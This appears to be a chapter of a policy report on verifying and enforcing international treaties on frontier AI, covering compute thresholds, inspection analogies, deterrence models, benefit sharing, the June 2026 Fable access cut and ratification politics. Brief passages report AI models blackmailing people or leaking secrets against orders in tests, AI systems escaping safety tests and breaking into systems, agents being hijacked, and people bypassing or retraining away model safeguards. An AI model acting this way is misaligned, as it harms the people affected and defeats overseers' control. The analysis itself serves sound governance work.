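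Part of this already works on a small scale. The UK AI Security Institute has run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. But the participants were cooperating, so the pilot is little evidence of how the methods would hold up against a rival intelligence service with years to prepare. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that work on verification could also serve as a guide for evaders.

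Secrecy matters less for some of the evidence. Knowing where a data centre is would not help a competitor much, and Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. It would make sense for A and B to start by exchanging lists of chips and sites, and to allow access to models only after they have tested the protections.

### The most demanding case: MIRI's draft agreement

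Some proposals would limit training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the strictest. It was drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that thinks that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. The agreement would ban training any model with more than 10^24 operations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would cover models well behind today's frontier, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. The comparable bans in three other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed start between 10^25 and 10^27.

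Governments would have to use company reports, power records, intelligence and surprise inspections to find the world's existing AI chips, and then gather them in monitored facilities. They would also track new chips and check whether chips in use were running existing models or training new ones. A council that began with only the United States and China would run the system.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, caps unmonitored clusters at the equivalent of 16 H100s. In the table above, 16 chips need five years to reach the banned level but about 18 days to reach the monitored level of 10^22, so small violations would still be possible. Under the draft, a 15-member council could order a surprise inspection by majority vote, so neither A nor B could block one alone.

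Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful AI and the American lead, impose costs on industry, and risk leaks through verification. They believe it would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but that the political will to do so does not exist.

The testing protocol that A, B and C have discussed would need much less checking. A's developer could train a model of any size if it declared the model and let independent testers examine it. If this duty began at 10^25 operations, the register could probably leave out clusters of a few hundred chips, which would need years to reach that threshold. MIRI's ban starts at 10^24 operations, which 1,000 chips could reach in a month.

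A missed site would also do more damage under MIRI's agreement than under a testing treaty, because one hidden training run could defeat the agreement's entire purpose. Under a testing treaty, a secret untested model would be a serious breach, but testing the other models would still be worthwhile. A developer must also reveal its model in order to sell it, and anyone can then ask for the test certificate. So a testing treaty can rely mainly on evaluators and fingerprints at first, while MIRI's depends on finding nearly every chip.

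### Better methods, modified models and military projects

Better training methods are the greatest threat to any system that counts chips. If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year, as in the earlier example, a task that takes 10,000 chips today will take about 1,100 in two years and 41 in five. Over the five years that Harack and colleagues allow for building the verification technology, the site would shrink from one that a satellite can find to one that fits in a container.

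MIRI proposes restricting the research as well, with interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. That looks very hard to verify, because a better algorithm may fit on a few pages and a researcher can memorise it. Baker and colleagues take a view that seems more realistic. They think states probably cannot keep a given ability out of reach forever, but can monitor the newest and largest models and use the time before others catch up to prepare defences. New frontier models may still need large sites even when old abilities no longer do.

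Open-weight models create a different gap in enforcement. Suppose B's developer releases a model that passed every test, and a criminal then retrains it to remove its safeguards. If this takes 10^21 operations, 16 H100s can do it in two days, and no inspector will notice. The new version's fingerprint would differ from that of the tested model, but the criminal has no reason to show it to anybody. Evaluators therefore have to try removing the safeguards themselves before release and test the resulting model. If it is too dangerous, the regulator can still block the release.

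A company's own use of a model before release is hard to see from outside because there is no product to examine. Such use is also becoming more important. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter claiming, according to IFP's summary, that their employers were close to fully automating AI research. Power meters and traffic records may reveal a model that is helping to design its successor if it runs on thousands of chips. But if 50 researchers use it on a small cluster, probably only one of them or an evaluator with access to the company's logs will reveal it.

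Military projects are the hardest to inspect. Harack and colleagues rate the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" even after five years of work. Inspectors would have to examine the software of a drone or missile, which could reveal to an enemy how to defeat the weapon. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that monitoring only military computing might be more acceptable than monitoring all frontier AI, because it would do less harm to innovation and privacy. But one state would need to know which of another's data centres were military, and the same model can write commercial software and plan a cyberattack.

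A compromise might leave weapons out and count the chips in large military data centres without examining what they compute. B would then at least know how much computing power A had kept out of the tests. Harack and colleagues also advise states to keep AI data centres away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspections reveal less.

### How far nuclear inspection is a guide

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does much of what a chip inspectorate would do. States declare their nuclear material, and inspectors count and seal it and install cameras. Both fields have a manageable number of sites. The IAEA covers roughly 1,300 facilities and other locations, while Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate, probably an undercount, of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. Both industries also depend on a few suppliers of specialised equipment.

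Inspectors can judge the purpose of uranium more easily than that of computation. Fuel for most power reactors is enriched to less than 5%, and weapons usually need about 90%, so an inspector with the right instrument can tell them apart. Chips are more like biology equipment. War on the Rocks reports that the scholars Vaynman and Volpe contrast fermenters, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, with missile silos, which are large, stay in one place and have few other uses.

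Nuclear work also leaves traces. In 1992, North Korea said it had separated plutonium only once, but the IAEA's samples showed it had done so several times. An AI developer, by contrast, can delete the records of a training run and send the finished model abroad in an afternoon. A bomb also needs about as much plutonium now as it did 50 years ago, so the IAEA doesn't have to look for smaller quantities every year.

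The most important difference between nuclear and AI inspections may be political. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections of states without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept only the inspections they volunteer for. A and B are the equivalent of the nuclear powers, but their developers are the ones that most need checking.

The treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer match. Under the 1987 treaty that banned their medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. Both teams checked what left the factories without seeing how it was made. Devices that record the traffic in and out of a data centre would follow the same principle. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States later judged from its own intelligence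 that a new Russian missile violated the treaty, and withdrew in 2019.

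## Why states would join and keep their promises

The missile treaty lasted for about three decades with no court or police force to enforce it. Either government could leave on six months' notice, and each stayed while it expected to be worse off without the treaty. An AI treaty would likewise depend on A, B and C each doing better by keeping the rules than by breaking them, and better as members than as outsiders.

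### When cheating pays

Suppose the testing protocol has the following yearly value to each country, in billions of dollars, compared with a world in which nobody tests. The figures are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Country | Everyone keeps the rule | It cheats while the others keep the rule | It keeps the rule while the others cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 25 | −20 |
| B | 30 | 40 | −10 |
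| C | 0.8 | 1 | −0.2 |

A has the most powerful models, so it has the most to fear from an accident at its own developer. It does better by testing only if B tests too. If there is an 80% chance that B will test, testing and cheating are each worth $20 billion to A on average, so A will test only if it thinks the chance is higher than that.

B is behind, and skipping the tests would help it catch up. Cheating leaves B $10 billion better off than complying, whether or not the others comply. Yet B would much prefer a treaty that everyone keeps to no treaty at all.

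To keep the rule, C must spend $200 million a year on a regulator to watch the data centres on its territory. C benefits from A's and B's tests whether or not it pays for the regulator, so it is tempted not to pay.

A penalty that costs B more than $10 billion would change B's choice and so remove A's doubts about B. C needs a payment instead. If A pays C $300 million a year on condition that C's regulator does its job, compliance is worth $1.1 billion to C and cheating is worth $1 billion. Without the condition, C would take the money and still go without a working regulator.

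If the threat of a penalty deters violations, nobody has to spend money imposing it, while payments that reward compliance must be made every year. But a state can avoid a treaty's penalties by not joining, so a treaty with only penalties may have few members.

### How large the penalty must be

B will keep the rule if the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught is greater than the gain from cheating. If the gain is $10 billion and the chance of being caught is 80%, the penalty must exceed $12.5 billion. At the 20% chance used earlier for a hidden data centre, the penalty must exceed $50 billion.

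Other countries must also be willing to impose the penalty. In the earlier trade example, excluding B cost A and B $60 billion a year each, so B might reasonably guess that A would go through with it only half the time. The expected penalty is then 20% × 50% × $60 billion, or $6 billion, and B cheats. If better inspections doubled the chance of detection to 40%, the expected penalty would be $12 billion and B would comply.

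False alarms also weaken deterrence. If inspectors wrongly accuse B 5% of the time when it complies, cheating raises its risk of punishment by only 15 percentage points, from 5% to 20%. The penalty needed to deter cheating would then rise from $50 billion to about $67 billion.

Cheating is hardest to deter when the gain from it is very large. If B's leaders believed that a secret lead in AI was worth $1 trillion, even a 40% chance of detection would require a penalty above $2.5 trillion, far more than the loss from any trade ban in these examples. Violations of a testing rule are much easier to deter, since a developer that skips a test gains perhaps a few months.

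### Why treaties tend to be small or shallow

B could also avoid the tests legally by never joining. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) argues that getting states to join is harder than getting members to comply. The worst a cheating member can do is behave as if it had left, so a threat strong enough to keep members in will also stop them from cheating.

His model uses identical countries. Suppose there are three, and each country gains 3 points whenever any one of them, including itself, tests. Members decide together what is best for the group, while an outsider does what is best for itself. The table compares two costs of testing.

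| | Testing costs 5 | Testing costs 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Each country's gain if all three test | 4 | 2 |
| Each remaining member's result if one leaves and the other two still test | Gains 1 | Loses 1 |
| What the remaining two do | Keep testing | Stop |
| What the country that left receives | 6 | 0 |
| Countries that stay in the treaty | Two | Three |

Every state gains more from the treaty when testing costs 5 points than when it costs 7, but at 5 the treaty cannot keep all its members. If one state left, the remaining two would hurt themselves by stopping their own testing, so their threat to stop is not credible. At 7 they would stop, so no state leaves, but the treaty's total gain is 6 points instead of 12.

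If there were 100 countries and testing cost 5 points, only two would stay in the treaty, and the world would get about 2% of the possible gain. All 100 would stay only if testing cost at least 297 points, and each would then gain at most 3. In *Barrett's paradox of cooperation*, Finus, Furini and Rohrer restate and fully prove the conclusion that many countries join only when there is little to gain.

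States keep most of their treaties, but we should be cautious about relying on that record. Barrett quotes the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, who attribute it to states avoiding the kind of deep cooperation that would need enforcement.

The model may underestimate how much states would cooperate on AI, because it assumes that members cannot exclude outsiders from a treaty's benefits. That is true of the ozone layer, but members can withhold chips, AI models and market access. Barrett himself notes that the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with outsiders and the Kyoto Protocol did not.

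Scholars also disagree about what the remaining members would do if a country left. *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements* (Chander and Tulkens, 2006) discusses two rival concepts of stability. Under the alternative to Barrett's, a country that leaves expects the others to stop cooperating altogether, so it would get 0 instead of 6 and has no reason to leave. That seems too hopeful here, because A is unlikely to stop testing its own models just because C has left.

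The small number of countries that matter is a better reason for optimism. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* concludes that cooperation among a few countries can bring large gains, and cites the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty as a success. Under the original 1911 treaty, Japan and Canada stopped hunting seals at sea. In return, each received 15% of the skins that the United States and Russia took on land. The treaty combined a common rule with shared proceeds, and it lasted until Japan left in 1941. An agreement between A and B looks more like the seal treaty than a climate treaty with 190 members, at least while so few countries can build frontier models.

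### Chips for Peace

The fullest attempt to combine the two bargains for AI is *Chips for Peace* by O'Keefe (2024), who also led the work on the Windfall Clause. He proposes that the United States and its democratic allies form the core of the agreement, because they contribute more than 90% of the value of the AI chip supply chain. Most other states could join if they accepted three commitments.

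- **Safety regulation:** Each member would hold frontier systems developed or used on its territory to common standards. The standards would cover only catastrophic risks, and models without dangerous capabilities would remain a matter for national law.
- **Benefit sharing:** The states that gain most from AI would fund programmes for the others. Recipients would help to write the terms from the start and could choose among cheap access to models, help in adapting them, reserved computing power, training and cash.
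- **Non-proliferation:** Members would keep high-risk systems away from non-members. They would protect model weights from theft and coordinate export controls on chips, which they might later extend to cloud computing and to the weights of dangerous models.

Each commitment makes the others easier to keep. Benefit sharing gives C a reason to pay for its regulator. Non-proliferation stops A's developer from escaping the rules by moving to a country outside the agreement. Regulation gives members some assurance that the chips and models they share won't help cause a disaster. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut off its access to advanced chips and models.

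O'Keefe says the plan probably works best if private companies build most frontier AI and governments regulate them in good faith, and he doubts that either condition will last. He also acknowledges that nobody knows whether states can monitor compliance at a cost they would accept. Arms control bodies are often short of money, and the plan's own body would need a lot of it.

B is a further difficulty because the core members are A's allies. O'Keefe leaves open whether the agreement should admit countries that are not democracies. He also notes that China is trying to build its own chip industry, and if it succeeds, B will lose much less by being excluded.

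C might join for the benefits alone. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* found that debates in many middle powers and emerging economies are mainly about dependency and market concentration, and that people there often see large cross-border risks as remote. This makes the payments more important. But joining would make C more dependent on A's chips and models, which is what it worries about.

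### Sharing benefits and sharing power

*Chips for Peace* offers C something useful, but it would not persuade B to give up a frontier programme. *Sharing the AI Windfall* explains why by distinguishing benefit sharing from power sharing. Sharing benefits leaves the balance of power between giver and receiver roughly unchanged. If A lets C's hospitals use a model that runs on A's servers, C is better off but no stronger relative to A. Power sharing shifts that balance, for example by giving B unmonitored use of A's best models or a vote on how A uses them.

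The essay suggests that benefits may be enough to get a state to regulate, but that a state (B) asked to stop developing its most advanced AI will probably want power. Without it, B would depend on the goodwill of the leading state (A) after giving up its only means of competing, and would have little to show for this if A broke its promise. The essay also suggests that a rival in B's position might attack A's data centres before A's lead became decisive.

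The essay admits that the line between the two is blurred, because a large and irrevocable payment is also a source of power. The safest benefits for A are those it can take back. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* argues for "controlled, revocable access", since the provider of a hosted model can monitor, limit or end its use at any time. O'Keefe worries that a recipient could leave the agreement but keep the chips or model weights, and wants benefits that a defector could not take with it. Hosted access meets that test, but C could keep a copy of any weights it received.

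Whatever protects A if C defects also leaves C exposed if A defects, because C's hospitals, banks and offices have to depend on a service that A can switch off.

### The access cut of June 2026

The US government has switched off such a service. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's foreign employees. The order did not explain the security concern in any detail.

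Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, but foreign partners in Anthropic's cyberdefence programme were still waiting for Mythos.

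Nobody broke a treaty, because these users were ordinary customers with no treaty right to the models. The government also seems to have been worried about hacking, and there is no sign that it wanted to pressure another country. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether the United States would break a formal promise, but strong evidence that access can end within hours, without notice to allies. It may not be an isolated case, since *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

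The Netherlands buys its AI abroad, and its government received no warning of the cut, the Dutch state secretary Aerdts (2026) told parliament in *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen*. Aerdts said that Europe had no model of comparable quality, but expected the loss of a single model to do little direct harm to Dutch competitiveness because enough good alternatives remained.

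This makes it hard to use access as an incentive. If C can easily replace A's model, it gains little from the offer of access and has little to fear from the threat to withdraw it. The incentive is strong if C can't easily replace the model, but then C has good reason to avoid depending on A.

Governments responded by talking about independence. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, quotes the EU's head of technology policy calling the cut "another wake-up call". He counts about 46 countries putting public money into some 135 AI projects of their own, though many of these must have started before June. Kerry was acting US commerce secretary when Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance in 2013, and he recalls that distrust of American technology outlasted the reforms that followed. Stanford FSI warns middle powers that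 their leverage over AI providers may work only once, because the providers will then look elsewhere. The same is probably true of A's leverage over C.

A treaty could make shared access more dependable without removing A's power to act in an emergency. It could require A to give written reasons within a day of suspending C's access, and experts from several members to review the suspension within two weeks. If the reviewers found no good reason for it, the treaty could require A to pay C a fixed sum for each day it lasted. O'Keefe similarly wants procedures that restrain "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states" when members coordinate their export controls.

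### Promises that outlast the need for them

Suppose A owes C $1 billion for ten years of enforcement. If A pays everything at the start, C can take the money and close its regulator. If A pays at the end, C has to trust A for a decade. If A pays $100 million after each annual inspection, neither can lose more than about one year's money or work.

Phased steps apply the same idea to larger commitments. *Sharing the AI Windfall* gives the example of China pausing some frontier development without dismantling the programme, so that it could restart if the United States broke its side of the deal. However, the United States would continue to fear a programme that China could restart quickly.

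Exit rules matter because a state can honour a treaty until it has what it wants and then leave. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. An AI treaty could require a longer notice period and let inspectors keep monitoring any chips that a country received as a member. A would have to keep paying during its own notice period, and C's duties would end when those payments stopped. But a long notice period only delays a government that is determined to leave. The Paris Agreement made its members wait three years before they could give a year's notice, and the United States left in November 2020, on the first day the rules allowed.

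A harder problem arises if A no longer needs its partners. Suppose their cooperation is worth $5 billion a year to A, which pays $3 billion for it. If A's lead grows until their cooperation is worth only $1 billion, A would be $2 billion a year better off if it stopped paying and lost their cooperation. *Sharing the AI Windfall* considers a more extreme case, in which AI gives the leader so much wealth and military strength that it can break almost any promise with little consequence. Other states might refuse a deal today because they expect this, even if they are wrong. The essay calls the problem formidable and does not claim to solve it.

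Escrow would partly protect a state against a partner that stops sharing revenue. The paying state would deposit money with a neutral third party, which would release it to the recipient if payments stopped. This has worked between enemies. After the hostage crisis of 1979 to 1981, Iran funded an account in the Netherlands to pay the awards of a claims tribunal, and American claimants collected more than $2 billion. Iran later let the balance fall below the agreed minimum, so the account needed constant attention.

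A $5 billion deposit would also mean little to a country that expected to gain $1 trillion. Shares in A's developer would be a better deposit, since their value should rise as A's lead grows, which is when A is most tempted to stop paying. But A's parliament could cancel the shares, because the company is incorporated under A's law. I can't think of an escrow arrangement that would keep a country with a decisive lead paying.

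*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building treaty commitments into a state's AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents would obey their government unless an instruction would violate a chosen treaty. If A's finance minister told one to withhold C's payment, it would refuse. The article suggests that such agents could let states make nearly irrevocable promises to share AI's benefits and accept fewer intrusive inspections.

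The proposal also responds to a danger AI creates for every treaty. Officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or leak them to the press. An AI agent loyal to its government and indifferent to the law would do neither. The article cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than people did.

The proposal has large gaps, some of which the article acknowledges. Developers cannot yet make agents follow rules reliably, and in tests leading models have blackmailed people or leaked secrets despite direct orders not to. Attackers can also hijack agents. B would still have to check that A was using the treaty-following version everywhere, so the verification problem remains. The finance minister could also bypass the agent by asking a human clerk to stop the payment. The idea looks more useful for preventing violations that a government doesn't intend than for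 binding one that has decided to cheat.

### What happened when states broke arms agreements

Wasil and colleagues examined violations and disputes under five sets of security agreements, all covering technologies with both civilian and military uses. The table adds what has happened since they wrote in 2024.

| Agreement | Violation or dispute | How it came to light | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
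| Biological Weapons Convention | A secret Soviet programme with over 50,000 staff | Defectors, from 1989 | Diplomatic pressure, as the treaty has no inspectors |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Iran's hidden nuclear work | An exiled opposition group, in 2002 | UN sanctions, then a deal in 2015 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Syrian attacks after it joined in 2013 | International investigations | Syria lost rights in the OPCW in 2021, but Russian vetoes blocked UN action |
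| New START, on US and Russian nuclear weapons | Russia refused inspections from 2022 | Russia announced it | Washington revoked inspectors' visas, and the treaty expired in February 2026 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, on exports | Russia blocked updates to the control lists | Members saw it at meetings | Other states set controls separately, because nobody can expel a member |

Penalties were slow or weak in most of these cases, and they depended on what the great powers wanted. The nuclear and chemical inspectorates could report a violation, but serious penalties were up to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto them. In terms of the deterrence condition, the chance of a penalty was often low even after everyone knew about the violation. The Wassenaar case should worry supporters of *Chips for Peace*, which O'Keefe thinks could begin as an export control group. Such a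 group needs a way to expel members and update its lists without unanimous consent.

Iran's case also shows that the stronger side can break off a bargain. Under the 2015 deal, Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. Iran kept to the limits for about another year and then began to exceed them. C's ministers could fairly cite this if A asked them to act first and collect their payments later.

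Under the Iran deal, if a party complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return automatically after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used this rule in 2025 and the sanctions returned, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. An AI treaty could copy this rule by suspending a violator's benefits automatically unless the members voted to continue them. That would suit C and other small states less well if A could trigger the suspension alone.

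All these agreements left the great powers with other powerful weapons. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. When the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, for instance, it still had nuclear ones. They consider an alternative, an international monopoly on advanced AI, which would need less intrusive monitoring but might erode national sovereignty. They conclude it is too soon to tell which approach is most feasible.

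The 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against long-range missiles held for 30 years, but it doesn't refute the claim. Those defences worked badly at the time, and the United States left the treaty in 2002 when it wanted to build better ones.

A better reply is that the testing protocol does not ask A or B to give up AI. They could develop any model that passed the tests, so the historical pattern would matter only if a model failed and the generals still wanted it. AI may also endanger the country that builds it, unlike a missile in its silo. If A's leaders believe that an untested model could escape their control, they have a reason to hold it back even without the treaty. That belief is why A does better by testing in the first table, as long as B tests too. If A's leaders stopped believing it, A's figures would look more like B's, and A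 would need a penalty as well.

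## Ratification and political support

Even if A's president decides the testing protocol is worth having, A still has to ratify it, and A's rules for approving treaties limit what the president can credibly promise.

### Three ways to bind the United States

In the United States, the president can ratify a treaty only after two-thirds of the senators present have consented, so 34 senators can block it when all 100 are present.

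Congress can also approve an international agreement by passing an ordinary statute, making it a congressional-executive agreement. The United States joined the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) and the WTO this way. In principle the statute needs only a majority in each house, but ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes. Congress can waive that requirement in advance, as it has often done for trade deals.

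Whether a US president submits an agreement as a treaty or as a statute can decide whether it is approved. In 1993, the Senate passed the NAFTA statute by 61 votes to 38. A UN convention on the rights of disabled people received the same vote in 2012 but failed, because the president had submitted it as a treaty, which requires a two-thirds majority.

A president can also make an executive agreement without a vote, using powers he already has under the Constitution or statute. President Obama accepted the Paris Agreement this way in 2016. President Trump left it, President Biden rejoined, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office in 2025. B would be unwise to close a project in return for a promise that a later president can withdraw.

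| What the United States promises | President alone | Two-thirds of the Senate | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| To warn others of serious incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| To sell chips only to certified countries | Largely, under existing export laws | Yes | Yes |
| To make developers have models tested | Only as far as existing laws allow | Probably needs a statute too | Yes |
| To tax developers | No | Needs a statute too | Yes |
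| To pay other countries | Only from money Congress has already provided | Needs a statute too | Yes |

The Constitution reserves taxing and spending for Congress, and tax bills must start in the House of Representatives. So 67 senators cannot tax a developer or send money to C on their own. A president cannot do this alone either. When President Bush told state courts to obey the international judges in the case of the Mexican prisoners, the Supreme Court held that he could not do so without Congress.

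Promises of money are especially fragile. In 2014, Obama pledged $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries. His administration had paid $1 billion by the time he left office, and Trump stopped the payments. Even a statute may not secure the money, because Congress votes on much of its spending one year at a time. C would be safer with a law that puts the levy in a dedicated fund and lets the fund pay out without a yearly vote, as Social Security does, though a later Congress could still repeal that law.

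A treaty with both tests and payments therefore needs majorities in both houses anyway, and submitting it as a treaty only adds the requirement of a two-thirds Senate vote. A single statute looks like the better choice, and any of the three frontier AI bills in Congress could supply part of it. Senators may complain that this bypasses them, since most arms control agreements have gone to the Senate as treaties. But in 1972 both houses approved the first limits on American and Soviet offensive missiles by joint resolution.

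### Approval in the European Union and China

In the EU, member governments authorise the European Commission to negotiate and later conclude the agreement themselves, usually with the European Parliament's consent. An agreement on common AI standards would normally need the support of 55% of the governments, representing 65% of the EU's population. Tax decisions need every government's agreement, so any one of them, such as Ireland, could block a levy on developers.

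If the agreement also covers powers that EU members have kept for themselves, each of the 27 must ratify it too. The EU signed a trade agreement with Canada in 2016, after the Belgian region of Wallonia delayed the signing, and about ten members had still not ratified it in 2025. However, most of that agreement has applied provisionally since 2017, and an AI treaty could also apply provisionally so that its tests start early.

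China's cabinet can approve minor agreements, but the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important ones, including any that conflict with Chinese law. In practice the Communist Party's leaders decide, so the formal step can be very quick. The committee approved the Paris Agreement on 3 September 2016, and President Xi Jinping handed over the ratification papers the same day. A quick vote gives other parties little reassurance, however, because China has no opposition party or independent court to object if its leaders later ignore a testing rule.

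### The Law of the Sea Convention

The best American test of a treaty that shares revenue is the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Congress accepted revenue sharing at first. In 1980, during the negotiations, it taxed American deep-sea miners 0.75% of the value of their minerals and set up a fund to hold the money for a future treaty. Nobody mined anything, so the tax raised nothing, and it expired after ten years.

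The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea went much further. A mining company would have owed $1 million a year before it produced anything. Under one payment option, it would later have owed 5% of the value of its output for ten years and 12% after that. President Reagan liked the convention's navigation rules but refused to sign because of its mining rules. Negotiators rewrote the mining rules in a 1994 agreement, which met most of the American objections.

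| American objection | Change made in 1994 |
|---|---|
| Heavy fees and royalties, fixed in the treaty | The Authority sets rates later, in line with those for mining on land |
| Miners must sell their technology to the Authority's own mining company | Duty removed |
| Members must finance that company | Duty removed, and the company must start with joint ventures |
| Limits on production, to protect mines on land | Limits removed |
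| Too little American influence | A guaranteed council seat for the largest economy, and groups of states that can block decisions |
| Other members could amend the mining rules without American consent | Special amendment procedure removed |
| Money might go to movements that Washington opposed | The largest contributors sit on a finance committee that decides by consensus |

The changes persuaded nearly every industrial country except the United States to join the convention, which hardly any had ratified before 1994. President Clinton signed the new agreement and sent both texts to the Senate on 7 October 1994. A month later the Republicans won control of the Senate, and Jesse Helms, the new chairman of its Foreign Relations Committee, refused to hold hearings. The committee approved the convention 19–0 in 2004 and 17–4 in 2007, with support from President George W. Bush, the Navy and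 the oil industry, but the full Senate never voted. In 2012, 34 Republican senators, exactly enough to block the convention, announced that they opposed it.

Opponents disliked the idea of foreign judges ruling on American conduct and an international body collecting American money. The 1994 agreement had not changed Article 82, which requires payments from the outer continental shelf. Opponents objected to the principle of these payments as well as the amount, although the sums would be modest. If an oil field there produced $2 billion of oil a year and the US government charged a 15% royalty, it would collect $300 million. At the top rate of 7% of the value of production, it would pass on $140 million of that, so the company need not pay anything extra.

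The United States also loses little by staying out of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, because it treats the navigation rules as customary law and other countries mostly accept this. In April 2025, Trump ordered officials to speed up deep-sea mining licences under a 1980 American law, without the International Seabed Authority's permission.

### How far the case applies to AI

One fairly safe lesson for negotiators of an AI treaty is that meeting a government's objections may not win over its legislature. The 1994 agreement gave the US government most of what it had asked for, but opponents relied on other objections. Luck also mattered, because if the agreement had reached the Senate a year earlier, it would have gone to a committee chaired by Claiborne Pell, who had championed ocean treaties for decades.

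The Senate's failure to approve the Law of the Sea Convention is only limited evidence that Americans will never share revenue, because the full Senate did not vote and the opponents had several reasons. In 1991, the Senate consented to the amendment that created the Montreal Protocol's fund, and American money has gone abroad through it ever since. That fund had a narrow purpose and a clear benefit for the United States, whereas a general share of AI profits would look more like the payments required by Article 82 of the Convention.

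An AI treaty could also make it expensive to stay outside. If the EU and other large markets bought models only from certified countries, American developers would lose sales unless the United States joined. American ships, by contrast, lose nothing from the country's absence from the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, because they can use the sea lanes anyway. The United States might retaliate instead of joining, as it threatened to do before it won its exemption from the global minimum tax.

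Safety rules without payments have a better record in the Senate. It approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 in 1997 and the New START limits on nuclear weapons by 71 to 26 in 2010. But in 1999 it rejected a ban on all nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48, partly because senators doubted that inspectors could detect small explosions. A safety-testing protocol would face similar doubts about whether inspectors could find hidden data centres. If C insisted that the safety and payment protocols start on the same day, and the president submitted both as treaties, 34 senators who disliked the payments could also block the safety protocol.

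### Where governments stood in December 2026

The year's diplomacy produced many statements but few commitments. In early September, every G20 member backed the American-led "Carolina Principles", which favour innovation, existing regulators and rules that address demonstrated harm rather than hypothetical risk, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). The EU signed but had reservations, and its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, pointed to the danger from rogue models.

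On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission asked for almost the opposite. *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they want mandatory testing before release and assessment by outside experts with enough access to judge the risks. Governments would coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members would consider creating a body to set standards, verify compliance and call states together when AI passes agreed thresholds. Germany, Canada and Australia signed, though all three had backed the Carolina Principles weeks before. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

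The 21 countries' call is easier to reconcile with the Carolina Principles than it appears. The countries justified it with recent cases in which AI systems escaped safety tests and broke into real systems, so they could argue that the harm is already demonstrated. An existing regulator could also run the tests, whereas a new international body would be much harder to reconcile with the Principles.

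Britain wants to broker an international agreement on AI when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN in September that he would seek common global principles and standards (B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder*, 2026). His proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). Britain is putting this agreement ahead of its own AI law, although some members of parliament want stronger oversight at home (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

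Burnham has some technical credibility. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, note that Britain's AI Security Institute was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. But according to Sputnik's *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026), which relays The Economist, he admits that finding controls acceptable to both Washington and Beijing will not be easy, and the summit is not until 27 and 28 November 2027. The Greek news site Enikos, relaying Politico, reports that he also faces internal disagreements and pressure from technology companies. The G20 cannot make law, so the compact would bind nobody unless governments later turned it into a treaty or national statutes.

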